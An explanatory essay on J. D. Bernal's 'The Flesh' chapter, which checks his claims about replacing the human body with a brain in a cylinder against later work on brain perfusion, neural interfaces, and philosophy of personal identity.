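# J. D. Bernal's "The Flesh": the brain in a cylinder and the mechanized human body

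## Why did Bernal think the human body would have to be replaced?

J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) is a short book of predictions about humanity's distant future. In its third chapter, "The Flesh", Bernal argues that people will one day give up their bodies and live as brains in rigid cylinders. Machinery would supply the brain with blood, and artificial senses and limbs would let it deal with the world outside. He called such a person a mechanized man. He thought his whole scheme for the future, "or something like it", had about an even chance of coming true.

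Bernal (1901–1971) was then in his late twenties and lectured at Cambridge on structural crystallography, which uses the way crystals scatter X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged in solids. He had already determined the structure of graphite, and he later helped apply the same technique to the molecules of living things. He came from a Catholic family in County Tipperary, became an atheist and a socialist, and joined the Communist Party in 1923. This was his first book. When Jonathan Cape reissued it in 1970, he wrote in a new foreword that it held the seeds of much of his later thinking.

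It first came out in To-Day and To-Morrow, a series of small books about the future that C. K. Ogden edited for the London publisher Kegan Paul. The series ran to 110 volumes, according to *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*, and its writers included Bertrand Russell, Vera Brittain and Robert Graves. Contributors described the present state of a subject, such as war, clothes or sleep, and then projected it forward, usually by about a lifetime, though Bernal looked much further ahead.

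Bernal's title comes from medieval theology, in which the world, the flesh and the devil tempt the Christian soul. He made them enemies of the *rational* soul. The world is brute nature, meaning heat and cold, matter and energy. The flesh is living things, especially the human body and its diseases. The devil is the irrational part of the mind, with its desires, fears and stupidities.

Bernal thought predictions go wrong because people mistake what they want for what will happen and treat the accidents of their own society as permanent features of the universe. His leading principle, borrowed from the geologist Charles Lyell, was that the present state of things and the forces now at work in it already contain the future. But different fields develop at unpredictable rates and affect one another, so Bernal followed progress against each enemy separately and combined the results in a later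 chapter called "Synthesis". In following each one, he assumed that people stay the same in every other respect, which he admitted was arbitrary. Much of the argument in "The Flesh" therefore depends on the assumption that the body changes and the mind does not.

### The argument of "The Flesh"

1. Natural evolution is too slow. People have lost some hair and their wisdom teeth are failing, but they change their surroundings so much faster that the body might as well be fixed. Hygiene and eugenics, the selective breeding of humans, can produce healthy and long-lived people without altering the species.
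2. Altering the germ plasm, the hereditary material in egg and sperm, is slow as well. It might yield as much variety as breeders have got from dogs and goldfish, or even new species, but always within the limits of flesh and blood.
3. People already extend their bodies. The ape-ancestor picked up a stone; clothes and spectacles followed. Nearly all these additions stay outside the skin, so the decisive step is to put foreign parts inside living tissue. Evolution can only rework what it has, as when a piece of fish gut became a swimming bladder and then a lung. Surgeons need not keep to its methods.
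4. Machines and chemistry have made limbs and digestion largely useless. An animal moves its limbs to get food and uses its organs to turn the food into blood. For someone who lives by thinking, this is "a highly inefficient way of keeping his mind working".
5. The same person needs more than the body offers: more senses, more means of action than two hands and two feet, and a better organized brain. Useless parts must take on new functions or go.
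6. "After all, it is brain that counts." A brain with a supply of fresh blood is alive, and an experiment on a dog had persuaded Bernal that surgeons could keep one so. When the body around it wears out, its owner will have to abandon either the body or life.

Bernal meant the reasoning seriously, but he asked readers to take the details as a fable because surgery and biochemistry were not yet advanced enough for exact forecasts.

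When Bernal dismissed the germ plasm, he had a rival in mind, the Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who had written the first volume of the series. In Haldane's (1924) *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, a rather stupid undergraduate of the future recounts the triumphs of biology. Two researchers produce the first ectogenetic child, developed outside the womb, in 1951. By the undergraduate's time, fewer than 30 per cent of the country's children come from a mother's womb, and a small, carefully chosen group of men and women supplies the next generation. Haldane also imagined elections in which voters choose their descendants' talents and one candidate offers a prehensile tail.

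Selection works one generation at a time, so Bernal was fair to call it slow. His complaint that the germ plasm is "a very inaccessible unit" is less true now that biologists can read and edit genes. Bernal himself, in his 1968 foreword, ranked the discovery of DNA's double helix above every other in modern science. His point about the limits of altering heredity holds up better, because an edited embryo still grows into a creature of flesh and blood, and changes to egg and sperm do nothing for people already alive.

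Haldane also saw "perhaps equally great possibilities" in improving the individual directly, through glands and drugs for instance, but he thought physiologists could as yet only guess at the obstacles. Bernal pursued this direct approach, which Haldane had left undeveloped. Haldane's closing list of human conquests (space and time, matter, the body, the dark elements of the soul) closely resembles Bernal's three enemies.

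Bernal cited Bernard Shaw as an example of the desire to live longer. In Shaw's play *Back to Methuselah* (1921), people live for centuries because they will it. Bernal sympathized with the wish for hundreds of years to experience and learn, but he did not share Shaw's vitalism, the belief that life has a force of its own beyond physics and chemistry. Without that faith, he thought, people would need artificial means to live that long. He thought even the best human that doctors and eugenists could hope to produce, with an average life of perhaps 120 years, would still be mortal and would feel that mortality more and more.

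### Do the limbs take nine-tenths of the food?

One of Bernal's premises can be checked numerically. He wrote that a civilized worker's limbs are "mere parasites" that demand nine-tenths of the energy in food, and he described the regular exercise they need to prevent disease as a kind of blackmail. He gave no source for the nine-tenths figure.

The shares in the table below come from *Scaling of organ masses in mammals and birds* and are for an adult at rest. *The relationship between organ-tissue body composition and resting energy expenditure* gives a total of about 26 kcal per kilogram of body mass a day at age 18, so a 70 kg person would use 1,820 kcal a day, or 88 watts.

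| Tissue | Share of body mass | Share of resting energy | kcal a day | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2.0% | 20.2% | 370 | 18 |
| Liver | 2.6% | 21.6% | 390 | 19 |
| Heart | 0.5% | 8.7% | 160 | 8 |
| Kidneys | 0.4% | 8.2% | 150 | 7 |
| Skeletal muscle | 40% | 22% | 400 | 19 |
| Fat | 21% | 15% | 270 | 13 |
| Everything else | 33.5% | 4.3% | 80 | 4 |

At rest, all the muscles together use about as much energy as the brain, and some of that muscle is in the trunk. A separate estimate gives a similar result, with 28 kg of muscle using 13 kcal per kilogram a day, or 364 kcal in total.

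A worker uses more energy than a body at rest. Suppose, in Bernal's favour, that all the energy above the resting total goes to muscle. (Some of it goes to digestion: Barr and Wright measured 137 kcal for one cheese-sandwich meal, according to the *International society of sports nutrition position stand*.) Muscle then takes 43 per cent of the energy on a day of 2,500 kcal, 53 per cent at 3,000 kcal, and 65 per cent at 4,000 kcal, which means hard physical labour. The other tissues still use 1,420 kcal, so the worker would have to burn 14,200 kcal a day for muscle's share to reach nine-tenths. No ordinary worker comes near that, and Bernal had in mind the kind of worker who uses the limbs least.

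His figure does fit the share of energy used by everything except the brain, which is 88 per cent on 3,000 kcal a day, with the brain taking the other 12. Perhaps he meant this, since he goes on to complain that the internal organs wear themselves out in serving the limbs. But the liver, heart and kidneys use nearly two-fifths of the body's resting energy while the limbs lie still, and part of their work keeps the brain alive, so a brain without limbs would still need something to do that work.

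Even if the nine-tenths figure were correct, the limbs would not be useless. Bernal was measuring thought per unit of food, which matters when food is scarce, but his own chapter on the material world predicts cheap synthetic food and a population secure from want. In such a world, a thinker could easily feed limbs that did no work. The measure also leaves out everything people do with their bodies for its own sake. Bernal knew this, since he allows his future people sixty to a hundred and twenty years for such things as dancing, poetry and love-making before the operation.

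Thinking may also be harder to separate from the body than Bernal supposed. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the brain has always evolved as part of an animal that had to move. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second; practised movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube do the rest. Jiang also takes up a suggestion by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that muscle may set the timing of brain activity. Brain rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals while brain volume has grown several thousandfold, and the proteins that make muscle contract have hardly changed either. This conjecture does not show that a brain would stop thinking without its limbs, but it is a reason to be cautious about calling them "useless".

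Bernal partly conceded the point. In "Synthesis", where he drops the assumption that the mind stays fixed, he writes that the connections between mind and body must exceed our imagination. He expected people to alter the body even though nobody would be able to predict whether doing so would greatly increase a person's mental grasp or "wreck the whole organism".

### Would better tools do as well?

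Bernal himself raised the most practical objection, that sufficiently responsive machines outside the body would give the same increase of control without surgery. He answered that a surgically altered man might at first perform worse than a healthy one but "would still be better off than a dead man". He added that the human make-up must sooner or later become the limiting factor in human development, and that the mechanized man would then begin to show an advantage.

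The comparison with death is a good but limited answer. Bernal's example is an eminent physiologist who has broken his neck or worn his body out, and who would not be helped by external machines that only add to a person's control. Everyone's body eventually fails, so the argument covers more people than it first seems to. But it justifies replacing the body only as a last resort, not while the body still works. It also requires the brain to outlast the body by a wide margin. Bernal guessed, without evidence, that a brain might last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years under ideal care. If brain cells age at anything like the rate of other tissues, the operation would extend life very little. Life in the cylinder must also be bearable, and Bernal claimed only that it was "perhaps preferable to complete extinction".

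Bernal's argument from the body's limits is weaker. Any fixed body has limits, but better tools keep shifting them, and "sooner or later" is too vague to check. Bernal also wrote of man's "physiological and psychological make-up", which includes the brain, yet he proposed keeping the brain.

There is now some evidence on where the limit lies. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the human senses gather about a billion bits of information a second, while a person's overall throughput is about ten. The smaller number counts only choices that alter the outcome of a task. For example, a typist who hits ten keys a second works at about ten bits a second, because each character of English text carries about one bit of information, by a common estimate. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count. Typing, movement, perception and memory all come out at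 roughly this rate. *Thinking Slowly*, Caltech's account of the research, concludes that people would communicate no faster through neural interfaces, which are devices that exchange signals directly with nerves or brain cells.

If this is right, replacing the hands and mouth would not speed a person up much. Neither would adding senses, because the existing ones already take in a hundred million times more information than gets through. A new sense could still bring a new *kind* of information, but an instrument with a screen does that from outside the body, which was the original objection.

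The evidence does not settle the matter. As Jiang notes, every estimate comes from people using natural bodies, so the brain could be producing plans faster than the body can express them, and bypassing a slow or damaged channel does bring real gains. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whose criticism appears in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), object that the low limit seems to hold only for deliberate thought. They say it does not apply to the control of movement, which is mostly unconscious and occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord. If they are right, the limbs Bernal called parasites would occupy most of the nervous system, but a mechanized man might use all that capacity to control machines.

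Even if the body does turn out to be the bottleneck, it would make sense to augment it only where it limits us. Bernal mentions that new apparatus could be attached gradually to a living person's spare nerves. Someone who took that route could stop long before having their brain put in a cylinder.

### The advantage in space

Bernal gives a further reason in "Synthesis", where he applies the point about energy more effectively, to life in space. He expected people to settle there in hollow globes about ten miles across, which would have to hold in an atmosphere, produce food and recycle all waste. Most of this equipment would be there to support bodies. A person who had shed most of the body, and so needed much less oxygen and watery food, could live without the globe. Bernal compared this advantage to that of a flexible, naked animal cell over a plant cell enclosed by its walls.

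Food is cheap enough on Earth that saving energy this way is pointless, but a sealed vessel has to supply all the energy its passengers use. By the figures above, a resting brain needs 18 watts and a resting person 88, so keeping only the brain would save nearly four-fifths, not counting the power for the artificial heart and lungs. Long life would also help. Bernal estimated that journeys to other stars would take hundreds or thousands of years, so unaltered travellers would leave knowing that only their remote descendants could arrive. A brain that lasted for centuries might complete the shorter trips itself.

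This argument for replacing the body applies only to people who want to live in space. Bernal also foresaw instruments that would let a person see, touch and handle things at great distances. With these, someone with an unaltered body could explore much of the solar system from home, at least as far out as the signal delay was tolerable.

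## How would a brain in a cylinder live, sense and act?

A mechanized man starts life in what Bernal calls an "ectogenetic factory", an idea he took from Haldane. A century later, growing a baby entirely outside the womb was still a distant prospect, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *JBS Haldane and the Birth of IVF* (2023). The child grows up in an ordinary body and keeps it for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, a stage Bernal calls larval. During this stage, people can enjoy themselves without guilt about wasting time, and may "perhaps incidentally" help to produce the next generation.

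The next stage is like a chrysalis. Surgeons transform the existing organs and graft on new sensory and motor machinery, a process Bernal admits would be "rather unpleasant". The patient then learns to interpret the new senses and practises with the new limbs before emerging as "a completely effective, mentally directed mechanism". The patient dies three hundred or perhaps a thousand years later. On these figures, a person would spend 6 to 29 per cent of life in a body.

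Human surgeons would perform the first operations, but Bernal expected mechanized doctors to take over the profession quickly and to operate through machines. The operation would become the normal end of ordinary life only if the first patients found their new existence tolerable. Bernal does not address the problem that patients would have to master a new set of senses at sixty to a hundred and twenty years old, when people generally learn new skills more slowly than the young do.

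Bernal did not expect everyone to take the same form. The machine he describes is an early model for someone who wants to do science. He thought no one could imagine the shapes people might choose for the sake of beauty.

### Inside the cylinder

The case is a short, rigid cylinder, probably made from "one of the new fibrous substances" rather than metal. In his chapter on the material world, Bernal predicts that chemists will design materials molecule by molecule and end the age of metals. Supports protect the brain from shock, and a liquid like the cerebrospinal fluid that surrounds the brain in the skull circulates over it at a constant temperature.

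Blood circulates through the brain's own arteries and veins, which connect to an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside the cylinder. Much of this equipment might consist of living organs, arranged so that one could fail or be removed for repair without interrupting the blood supply. Bernal mentions no kidneys or liver, though something would have to clean the blood and control its chemistry.

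The eyes and ears stay attached to the brain at the front of the case. The eyes look into an optical box, where the owner can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. The ears are connected to microphones and remain the main organs for receiving wireless. The design is cautious, since a natural eye looking into a better instrument needs no new connection to the brain. However, someone with an ordinary body could use the same instruments.

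Bernal would extend smell and taste outside the case and turn them into "chemical testing organs", which would be more conscious and less emotional than the senses they replace. He concedes that the organs of smell may be too close to the brain for this, in which case the chemical sense would have to work indirectly. The nerves for touch, temperature, muscle position and the internal organs would connect to the matching parts of the machinery. The owner would presumably feel where an artificial arm was, and might notice a fault in the blood supply as other people notice a stomach ache.

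A set of limbs near the brain replaces the mouth, tongue and hands. Bernal modelled the limbs on those of crustaceans, whose antennae, jaws and legs are all variations on one type of appendage. His versions range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers. Other organs produce sounds, colours and wireless signals.

The brain also has "self-repairing organs", which it uses to look after the rest of the machinery, especially the blood supply. They stop working if the brain loses consciousness, and Bernal accepted that someone else would then have to help, though he expected such accidents to be rare. But a brain loses consciousness within about ten seconds of losing its blood flow, so it would have almost no time to repair a failed pump. The safety of the design depends much more on spare organs that take over automatically than on these repairs.

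Equipment for moving about is detachable, with one kind for walking pace, one for fast travel and one for flight.

### Joining nerves to machines

The scheme depends on connecting nerves to apparatus for both sensing and acting. Bernal reasoned that physiologists already knew nerve impulses were electrical, so the rest was "a matter of delicate surgery". A detector would turn whatever it measured into impulses in a sensory nerve. To control a machine, the brain would fire a motor nerve as if to move a finger, and a device on the end of the nerve would pick up the impulses and drive the machine. For machines that do not run on electricity, he suggested leaving a piece of living muscle on the nerve to contract as usual and pull on the mechanism.

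Bernal wanted new senses as well as replacements for the old ones, including eyes for infra-red, ultra-violet and X-rays, ears for sounds too high to hear, and detectors for wireless waves, electric current, extreme temperatures and various chemicals. He proposed that surgeons attach these detectors to some of the many nerves that carry sensations of heat, cold and pain, which the body could spare. The owner would then train the nerves for their new job. Some pain nerves would keep something like their old function and signal breakdowns in the machinery. A mechanized man would also have spare nerve connections so that he could add senses and limbs throughout his life.

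The training is harder than it sounds, because a signal in a cold nerve feels cold whatever caused it, which is why menthol feels cool on warm skin. Someone with an X-ray detector connected to those nerves would at first feel a chill whenever X-rays struck the detector, and would have to learn what the chill meant. That would be useful, but it might never become a new kind of experience, as different from cold as colour is from sound. The number of nerve fibres is also a problem. A few could indicate that a wireless signal was present, but an infra-red eye that formed detailed images would need far more, since about a million fibres run from each human eye to the brain.

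### Where would the body end?

A machine that acts as an eye or a hand does not have to be near the brain. Bernal imagined remote organs for sight, hearing, chemical testing and the feel of textures, and others for handling materials. Because people who could see and work anywhere would have little reason to travel, he expected most brains to stay in one place, where they would be safer and conditions would be steadier. Only "some of the more active" would still go to see things for themselves.

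Distance would delay their actions. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a person on Earth who moved a mechanical hand there would wait about 2.6 seconds to feel the result. In "Synthesis", Bernal observes that a tennis player treats the ball's position a moment ahead as part of the present, and that in animals this present lasts up to a second or so. He thought a mechanized man's present might span years or centuries. A delay of seconds would hardly matter to such a person, but Bernal does not explain how the brain would acquire this sense of time.

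The distant organs would belong to people only while they were using them, and anyone else could operate them equally well, so it is hard to say what one person's body is. Bernal had already counted clothes and spectacles as parts of the "effective human body", which suggests that a body is whatever its owner senses and acts with. By that definition, an arm could be part of one person's body in the morning and another's in the afternoon. If a body is instead whatever keeps its owner alive, it includes only the brain, the case and the blood supply, and even the organs that supply the blood are interchangeable. Only the brain belongs permanently to one person, and the next stage of the fable puts that in doubt as well.

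### Several brains as one

Bernal argued that if surgeons can join a nerve to an electrical device, they can also join it to a brain cell in another person, by wire or wireless. At first people would use these links to think together more efficiently. The links would gradually become permanent, until the brains worked as a single organism, which he called a compound mind.

Joining two brains would be much harder than joining a nerve to a machine. A surgeon can find out what a motor nerve does by watching the muscle it moves, but no single cell carries a thought. *Mindmelding*, a paper about connected brains and consciousness, describes a thought experiment that branches all the fibre bundles leaving one person's temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and runs the branches to another person's prefrontal lobes, behind the forehead. Each fibre has to meet its nearest counterpart, and further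 links must join the cortex to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. These connections are meant to let one person experience what is in another's mind, while Bernal wanted many minds to share everything.

Bernal thought the linked brains would keep "a certain individuality", because the connections inside each brain would be denser than those between brains. Individuality would then be a matter of degree, and enough links between brains would merge the members into the whole. He also expected a division of labour, with some minds looking after the others and some specializing in the senses, and he did not think all would be "of the same rank of importance". He preferred to call the resulting hierarchy a complex mind. It could follow geological change as if it were movement, and it could explore the inside of the Earth and the stars through remote instruments he called angels.

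Bernal describes membership in a compound mind as ecstasy, because people always separated by individuality would share feelings and memories freely. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) consider pairs of linked people, from loosely connected to fully merged, and identify dangers including psychological domination and the loss of identity and mental privacy. A hierarchy of minds seems especially open to domination, because a low-ranking member could not form an objection in private. In "Synthesis", Bernal says that the ego would be "impaired for the first time" and that each member would need to find some balance with the whole. He could not tell whether compound minds would merge into one intelligence or multiply and conflict.

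He also claimed that a compound mind would never die, except in a catastrophe. New members would replace old ones as they died, and each member's memories and feelings would pass "almost completely to the common stock" before death. This is plausible for the compound mind, which could outlive its members as a university outlives its teachers. But Bernal also meant it as a comfort to the members, and the argument is much weaker for them.

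Suppose a member transfers all its memories to the common stock and then lives for another year. During that year it is still a separate centre of thought, so its death ends something that the transfer did not save. The same would be true if it died immediately after the transfer. *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* raises a related objection, that the survival of people's past thoughts does not enable them to think new ones. Bernal could reply that living brains would continue to use the memories and would form new thoughts from them. Somebody would be thinking those thoughts, but it is not obvious that it would be the dead member.

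The philosopher Derek Parfit later developed the concept of quasi-memory, which fits this case closely. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) handout, a person quasi-remembers an experience if they have a belief about it that seems like a memory, someone really had the experience, and the belief depends on the experience in the way a memory does. Since that someone can be another person, the surviving members could quasi-remember a dead colleague's childhood without any of them being that colleague.

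Parfit's own view is more favorable to Bernal's idea. Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, argues that a person's identity through time is by nature a matter of degree. If it consists in the continuity of memories, beliefs, desires and character, a member whose memories pass to the group partly survives. But Parfit also considered two people fusing into one. According to the handout, the new person can keep both sets of memories but cannot be both an optimist and a pessimist, or intend both to go shopping and to stay at home. A compound mind with hundreds of members would face many such conflicts. It could take in a dead member's memories far more easily than the temperament and purposes that made the member an individual.

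Even the transfer of memories is uncertain. In his 1968 foreword, Bernal noted that memory now appeared to have a chemical basis. An electrical link carries the brain's activity, so if cells store memories in their chemistry or structure, the link would pass on only what one brain recalled, and the others would have to store it afresh.

### Replacing the brain cell by cell

The members' brains would still wear out, so Bernal looked for a way to renew them. He expected biologists to manufacture living matter and then improve on it, using a thousand materials where nature has only one. This matter would gradually take over "such inferior functions of the brain as memory, reflex actions, etc." Calling memory inferior is odd, since his argument about the compound mind depends on it. The brain would spread out into separate groups of cells, or even single cells, across a considerable space. It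 would no longer be able to move, but would not need to because it would have remote senses.

Spreading the brain out need not slow it down much. Radio signals cross 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, roughly the time a nerve signal takes to cross a living brain. The advantage is that every part would become accessible for repair, giving the brain "a practical eternity of existence". Bernal's only support for this is his claim that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic device "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

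Bernal gives no argument for this, and he says it only of one cell. His proposal requires it to hold for every cell, and the continuing consciousness must belong to the same person. The philosopher David Chalmers has since tried to establish both points. In Chalmers (2014), *Mind Uploading*, he imagines tiny devices replacing a brain's components one at a time, each responding to every input exactly as the original did. The person therefore behaves as before and still reports the same experiences.

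Chalmers considers whether consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade or remain as a brain's components are replaced one by one. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would have to switch it off. If it faded, there would be people with badly reduced experience who functioned normally and sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. He finds both hard to believe, and concludes that consciousness most probably remains throughout.

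The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the thought experiment assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, it would change as the replacement went on, and the person might not notice. Seth also doubts that exact substitutes are possible. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some nerve impulses also help to protect the cell from damaging by-products of its metabolism. If the substitutes behave differently from the originals, the person's behaviour may change too, and there is less reason to think that consciousness stays the same.

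Bernal's version avoids some of Seth's objections because his first replacements are a kind of living matter, which might use nitric oxide just as neurons do. But he wanted parts that were better than the originals, so they would not be the exact duplicates that Chalmers's main argument requires. Chalmers does think it reasonable to believe that a person survives gradual enhancement, provided each stage has enough psychological continuity with the one before. In "Synthesis", Bernal also says that beings in cold, empty space would find it an increasing advantage to contain no organic material at all, and Seth's objections apply in full to beings of that kind.

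Trying it out would not settle the question. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) points out that every test of consciousness ultimately relies on behaviour, such as what people report. If the new parts process information exactly as the old ones did, the patient will report feeling fine whether or not they are still conscious.

If consciousness does continue, does it still belong to the same person? Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced every month for a hundred months. It seems absurd that any one operation could kill him, since the ordinary death of brain cells might then be killing people all the time. And if Dave survives each operation, he survives them all. Chalmers adds that a single stream of consciousness could run from beginning to end, which he considers very strong grounds for saying that the person continues.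 He is "reasonably confident" that gradual replacement is a form of survival.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, answers by imagining a brain replaced with Lego. A person could probably survive having 1 per cent of the brain replaced, since people survive comparable head injuries, but nobody could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would do the work of the missing cells, but Weir responds that this matters only if preserving the brain's function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir also argues that an unbroken stream of experience would not show that Dave survives, because the early part could belong to Dave and the later part to a new being that has replaced him.

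Weir's example shows that small steps alone do not prove that a person survives, though it leaves open whether Dave dies. Weir concludes only that, on the ordinary all-or-nothing idea of a person, it is hard to judge which changes someone could survive. Other views are more compatible with Bernal's claim. If identity comes in degrees, as Parfit thought, there may be no definite answer to whether Dave has survived by the fiftieth month. Francescotti (2021) offers an account on which people are animals and can still survive the gradual replacement of most of their organic parts by inorganic ones.

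### Into light

Bernal extends the same process to all of humanity. The original living matter would dwindle until it survived, if at all, "as some curious relic", while the new life carried on its spirit but none of its substance. He thinks the change might be as gradual and imperceptible as the first appearance of life on Earth. Eventually humanity might lose its compact form, become "masses of atoms in space communicating by radiation", and perhaps turn entirely into light. He proposes no mechanism for this and says only that it may be an end or a beginning.

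He also says that consciousness itself "may end or vanish" at this point. This concession is surprising because he had relied on gradual change to preserve consciousness in the move from living cells to synthetic ones, yet here a long series of gradual changes may eliminate it.

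## How much of the proposal has been carried out?

Bernal wrote that the first step, keeping a brain alive on artificial blood flow, had "already been performed on a dog", and he counted this as three-quarters of the way to doing it with a person. The later steps were to join nerves to apparatus, add new senses and limbs, and link one brain to another. Researchers have since attempted all of these, with very uneven results.

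### A brain on artificial circulation

Bernal did not say which dog he meant, but the most likely source is the work of Sergei Bryukhonenko, a Moscow physiologist who invented a blood pump, the autojektor, between 1920 and 1923. He and his colleague Sergei Chechulin used it to keep severed dogs' heads alive. They demonstrated this at Soviet congresses from 1925 and published a paper on it in 1928, according to *Sergei Brukhonenko* (Ivanyushkin, Reznik and Popova, 2019). The story had reached the British press by the end of that year. *HEAD KEPT "ALIVE"* (1928), which New Zealand's Evening Star reprinted from Britain's *Sunday Chronicle*, describes a head that swallowed food, turned when someone called and "barked" without a sound.

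This identification is an inference, and there are other candidates. Bryukhonenko's former chief, Fyodor Andreyev, also claimed in a lecture to have revived a dog's head. A newspaper reported the lecture in March 1928 under the headline *DOG DIES TWICE*. In a separate experiment in 1926, Bryukhonenko stopped a dog's heart and kept blood moving through the whole animal for two hours (Szentgyorgyi, Butt and Krishnamoorthy, 2025, *Evolution of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*).

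Reports of how long the heads lived also differ. Salon's *Russians who raised the dead* gives about a hundred minutes for the 1925 machine and cites a February 1929 student newspaper for three and a half hours. The *Sunday Chronicle* reported three hours. These figures may all be right, since blood eventually clotted in the early machine and the two men kept improving it. But the longer times come from newspapers, so "up to a few hours" is the safest summary.

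Unlike an isolated brain, a head still has eyes, ears, skin and muscles. Without these, onlookers could not have seen that it was responding. Bernal wrote that for a brain to have fresh blood "is to be alive - to think". Bryukhonenko and Chechulin were more careful. In their 1928 paper, they listed the functions that had returned, then asked whether one could go further and use "that tempting term, namely, life". They thought physiology could not yet answer.

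The American neurosurgeon Robert White came closer to what Bernal described. In 1965 he removed the brains of six dogs and connected each to the blood vessels in a larger dog's neck, where it "acted as a second brain", as Science News put it at the time. *The history of head transplantation* (Lamba, Holsgrove and Broekman, 2016) gives survival times of six hours to two days. White recorded electrical activity in the transplanted brains and found that they used oxygen and glucose.

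In 1970 White joined four monkeys' heads to other monkeys' bodies. Within three or four hours the heads could chew, swallow, bite and follow things with their eyes, and their brain waves showed a waking pattern. The veins narrowed where he had stitched them, and the anti-clotting drug led to blood loss. Lamba and colleagues say in one place that the monkeys lived 6 to 36 hours and in another that they died after nine days. The shorter range is more credible, because they cite White's own paper for it and give no source for the nine days.

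All these animals depended on another animal's heart, lungs and liver. White had shown that a brain can survive removal for a day or two, but Bernal's proposal required machinery in place of the second animal. Hospitals now have part of that machinery. In 1975 a pump and an artificial lung supported a newborn girl's circulation for six days, and she grew up to have two children. The rest of her body still controlled her blood chemistry.

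In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale experimented on brains with no body attached. They took 32 pigs' brains from a slaughterhouse and, starting four hours after death, pumped a blood substitute through the vessels for six hours. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares their apparatus, BrainEx, to an artificial lung combined with a dialysis machine, so it also did the work of a kidney, which Bernal's description lacks. The fluid carried oxygen on haemoglobin but contained no blood cells. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* reports that circulation returned to the small vessels, cells resumed their metabolism, fewer cells died, and a small number of neurons tested outside the brain could still pass signals.

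The brains showed no coordinated electrical activity across their surface, and *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes this to rule out consciousness. The lack of such activity does not show that the brains could never have regained consciousness, because the Yale team had put drugs that suppress nerve activity into the fluid.

Two later pig experiments preserved or restored that activity. In *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (2023), Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues separated the blood supply of the head from that of the body in two anaesthetised pigs, leaving the brain in the head. A computer-controlled pump copied each animal's own pulse and pressure for five hours, and the brain's electrical activity hardly changed. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*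 (2024), researchers in Guangzhou perfused 27 pigs' brains outside the body with a fluid based on whole blood, some of them with a pig's liver in the circuit. With the liver, electrical activity returned even when the brain had gone 50 minutes without blood. Bernal had also suggested building the support system partly from living organs.

In the most recent work, Bexorg, a company that grew out of the Yale research, perfuses donated human brains to test drugs on them. Yophy (2026), in *Alzheimer et Parkinson*, reports that the brains are still functional 24 hours after death. Irzyk (2026), in *This Week In Science*, reports that their neurons fire with very little coordination and that the company keeps the brains under anaesthetic to reduce the activity further. Bexorg is therefore trying to suppress the brain activity that Bernal wanted to preserve.

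Parts of Bernal's first step have now been carried out. A removed brain survived for two days on another animal's blood, a machine maintained nearly normal brain activity for five hours, and human brains have metabolized outside the body without waking. None of these experiments showed a removed brain thinking. Bernal expected the brain to last at least three hundred years, about half a million times as long as the five-hour experiment.

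### Joining nerves to machines

Surgeons have gone much further with the second step, in both directions. In Paris in 1957, André Djourno and Charles Eyriès stimulated the auditory nerve of a deaf man through an implanted coil. He heard sounds and learned to recognize a few words. Cochlear implants, which developed from such experiments, are now routine.

Sight is harder to restore. In a European trial published in 2025, surgeons placed a chip two millimetres square under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Glasses fitted with a camera projected images onto the chip in near-infrared light, and the chip stimulated the remaining retinal cells. After a year, 26 of the 32 people tested could read at least two more lines on an eye chart. But the chip has only 378 pixels, far fewer than the optic nerve's million or so fibres.

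In the other direction, Eberhard Fetz showed in 1969 that monkeys could learn to make a single brain cell fire faster to earn food, guided by the needle of a meter. By 2025 a paralysed man had steered a simulated drone through an obstacle course by trying to move his fingers, almost exactly as Bernal expected people to control machines. Another paralysed man worked a robotic arm for seven months without anyone having to readjust the system. A third, whose motor neurone disease had made his speech almost unintelligible, spoke through a computer that turned his brain signals into a voice within about a fortieth of a second. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of his words, against 4 per cent when he spoke unaided.

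This step required a computer as well as the delicate surgery that Bernal foresaw. All three men had electrodes on or in the brain, where no single cell corresponds to a movement or a word, so a computer has to learn from many examples which patterns of firing go with which intention. Bernal was writing before electronic computers existed. His other suggestion, to leave living muscle on the end of a nerve, has worked well. From 2002 Todd Kuiken and colleagues in Chicago redirected the nerves of amputated arms into chest muscle. When the patient tries to close the missing hand, a patch of the chest contracts, and sensors on the skin detect this and trigger an artificial hand to close.

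### New senses and extra limbs

The closest work to Bernal's infra-red eye has been done on rats. In 2013 Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis at Duke University fixed an infrared detector to the heads of six rats and connected it to the part of the brain that handles touch from the whiskers. The detector's signal reached the brain as electrical pulses, which came faster when the infrared light was stronger. At first the rats scratched their faces, as if something were touching them. After about a month they swept their heads from side to side to find the source of the light and went to it for a reward. The same brain cells still responded to the whiskers, so the new sense had not displaced the old one.

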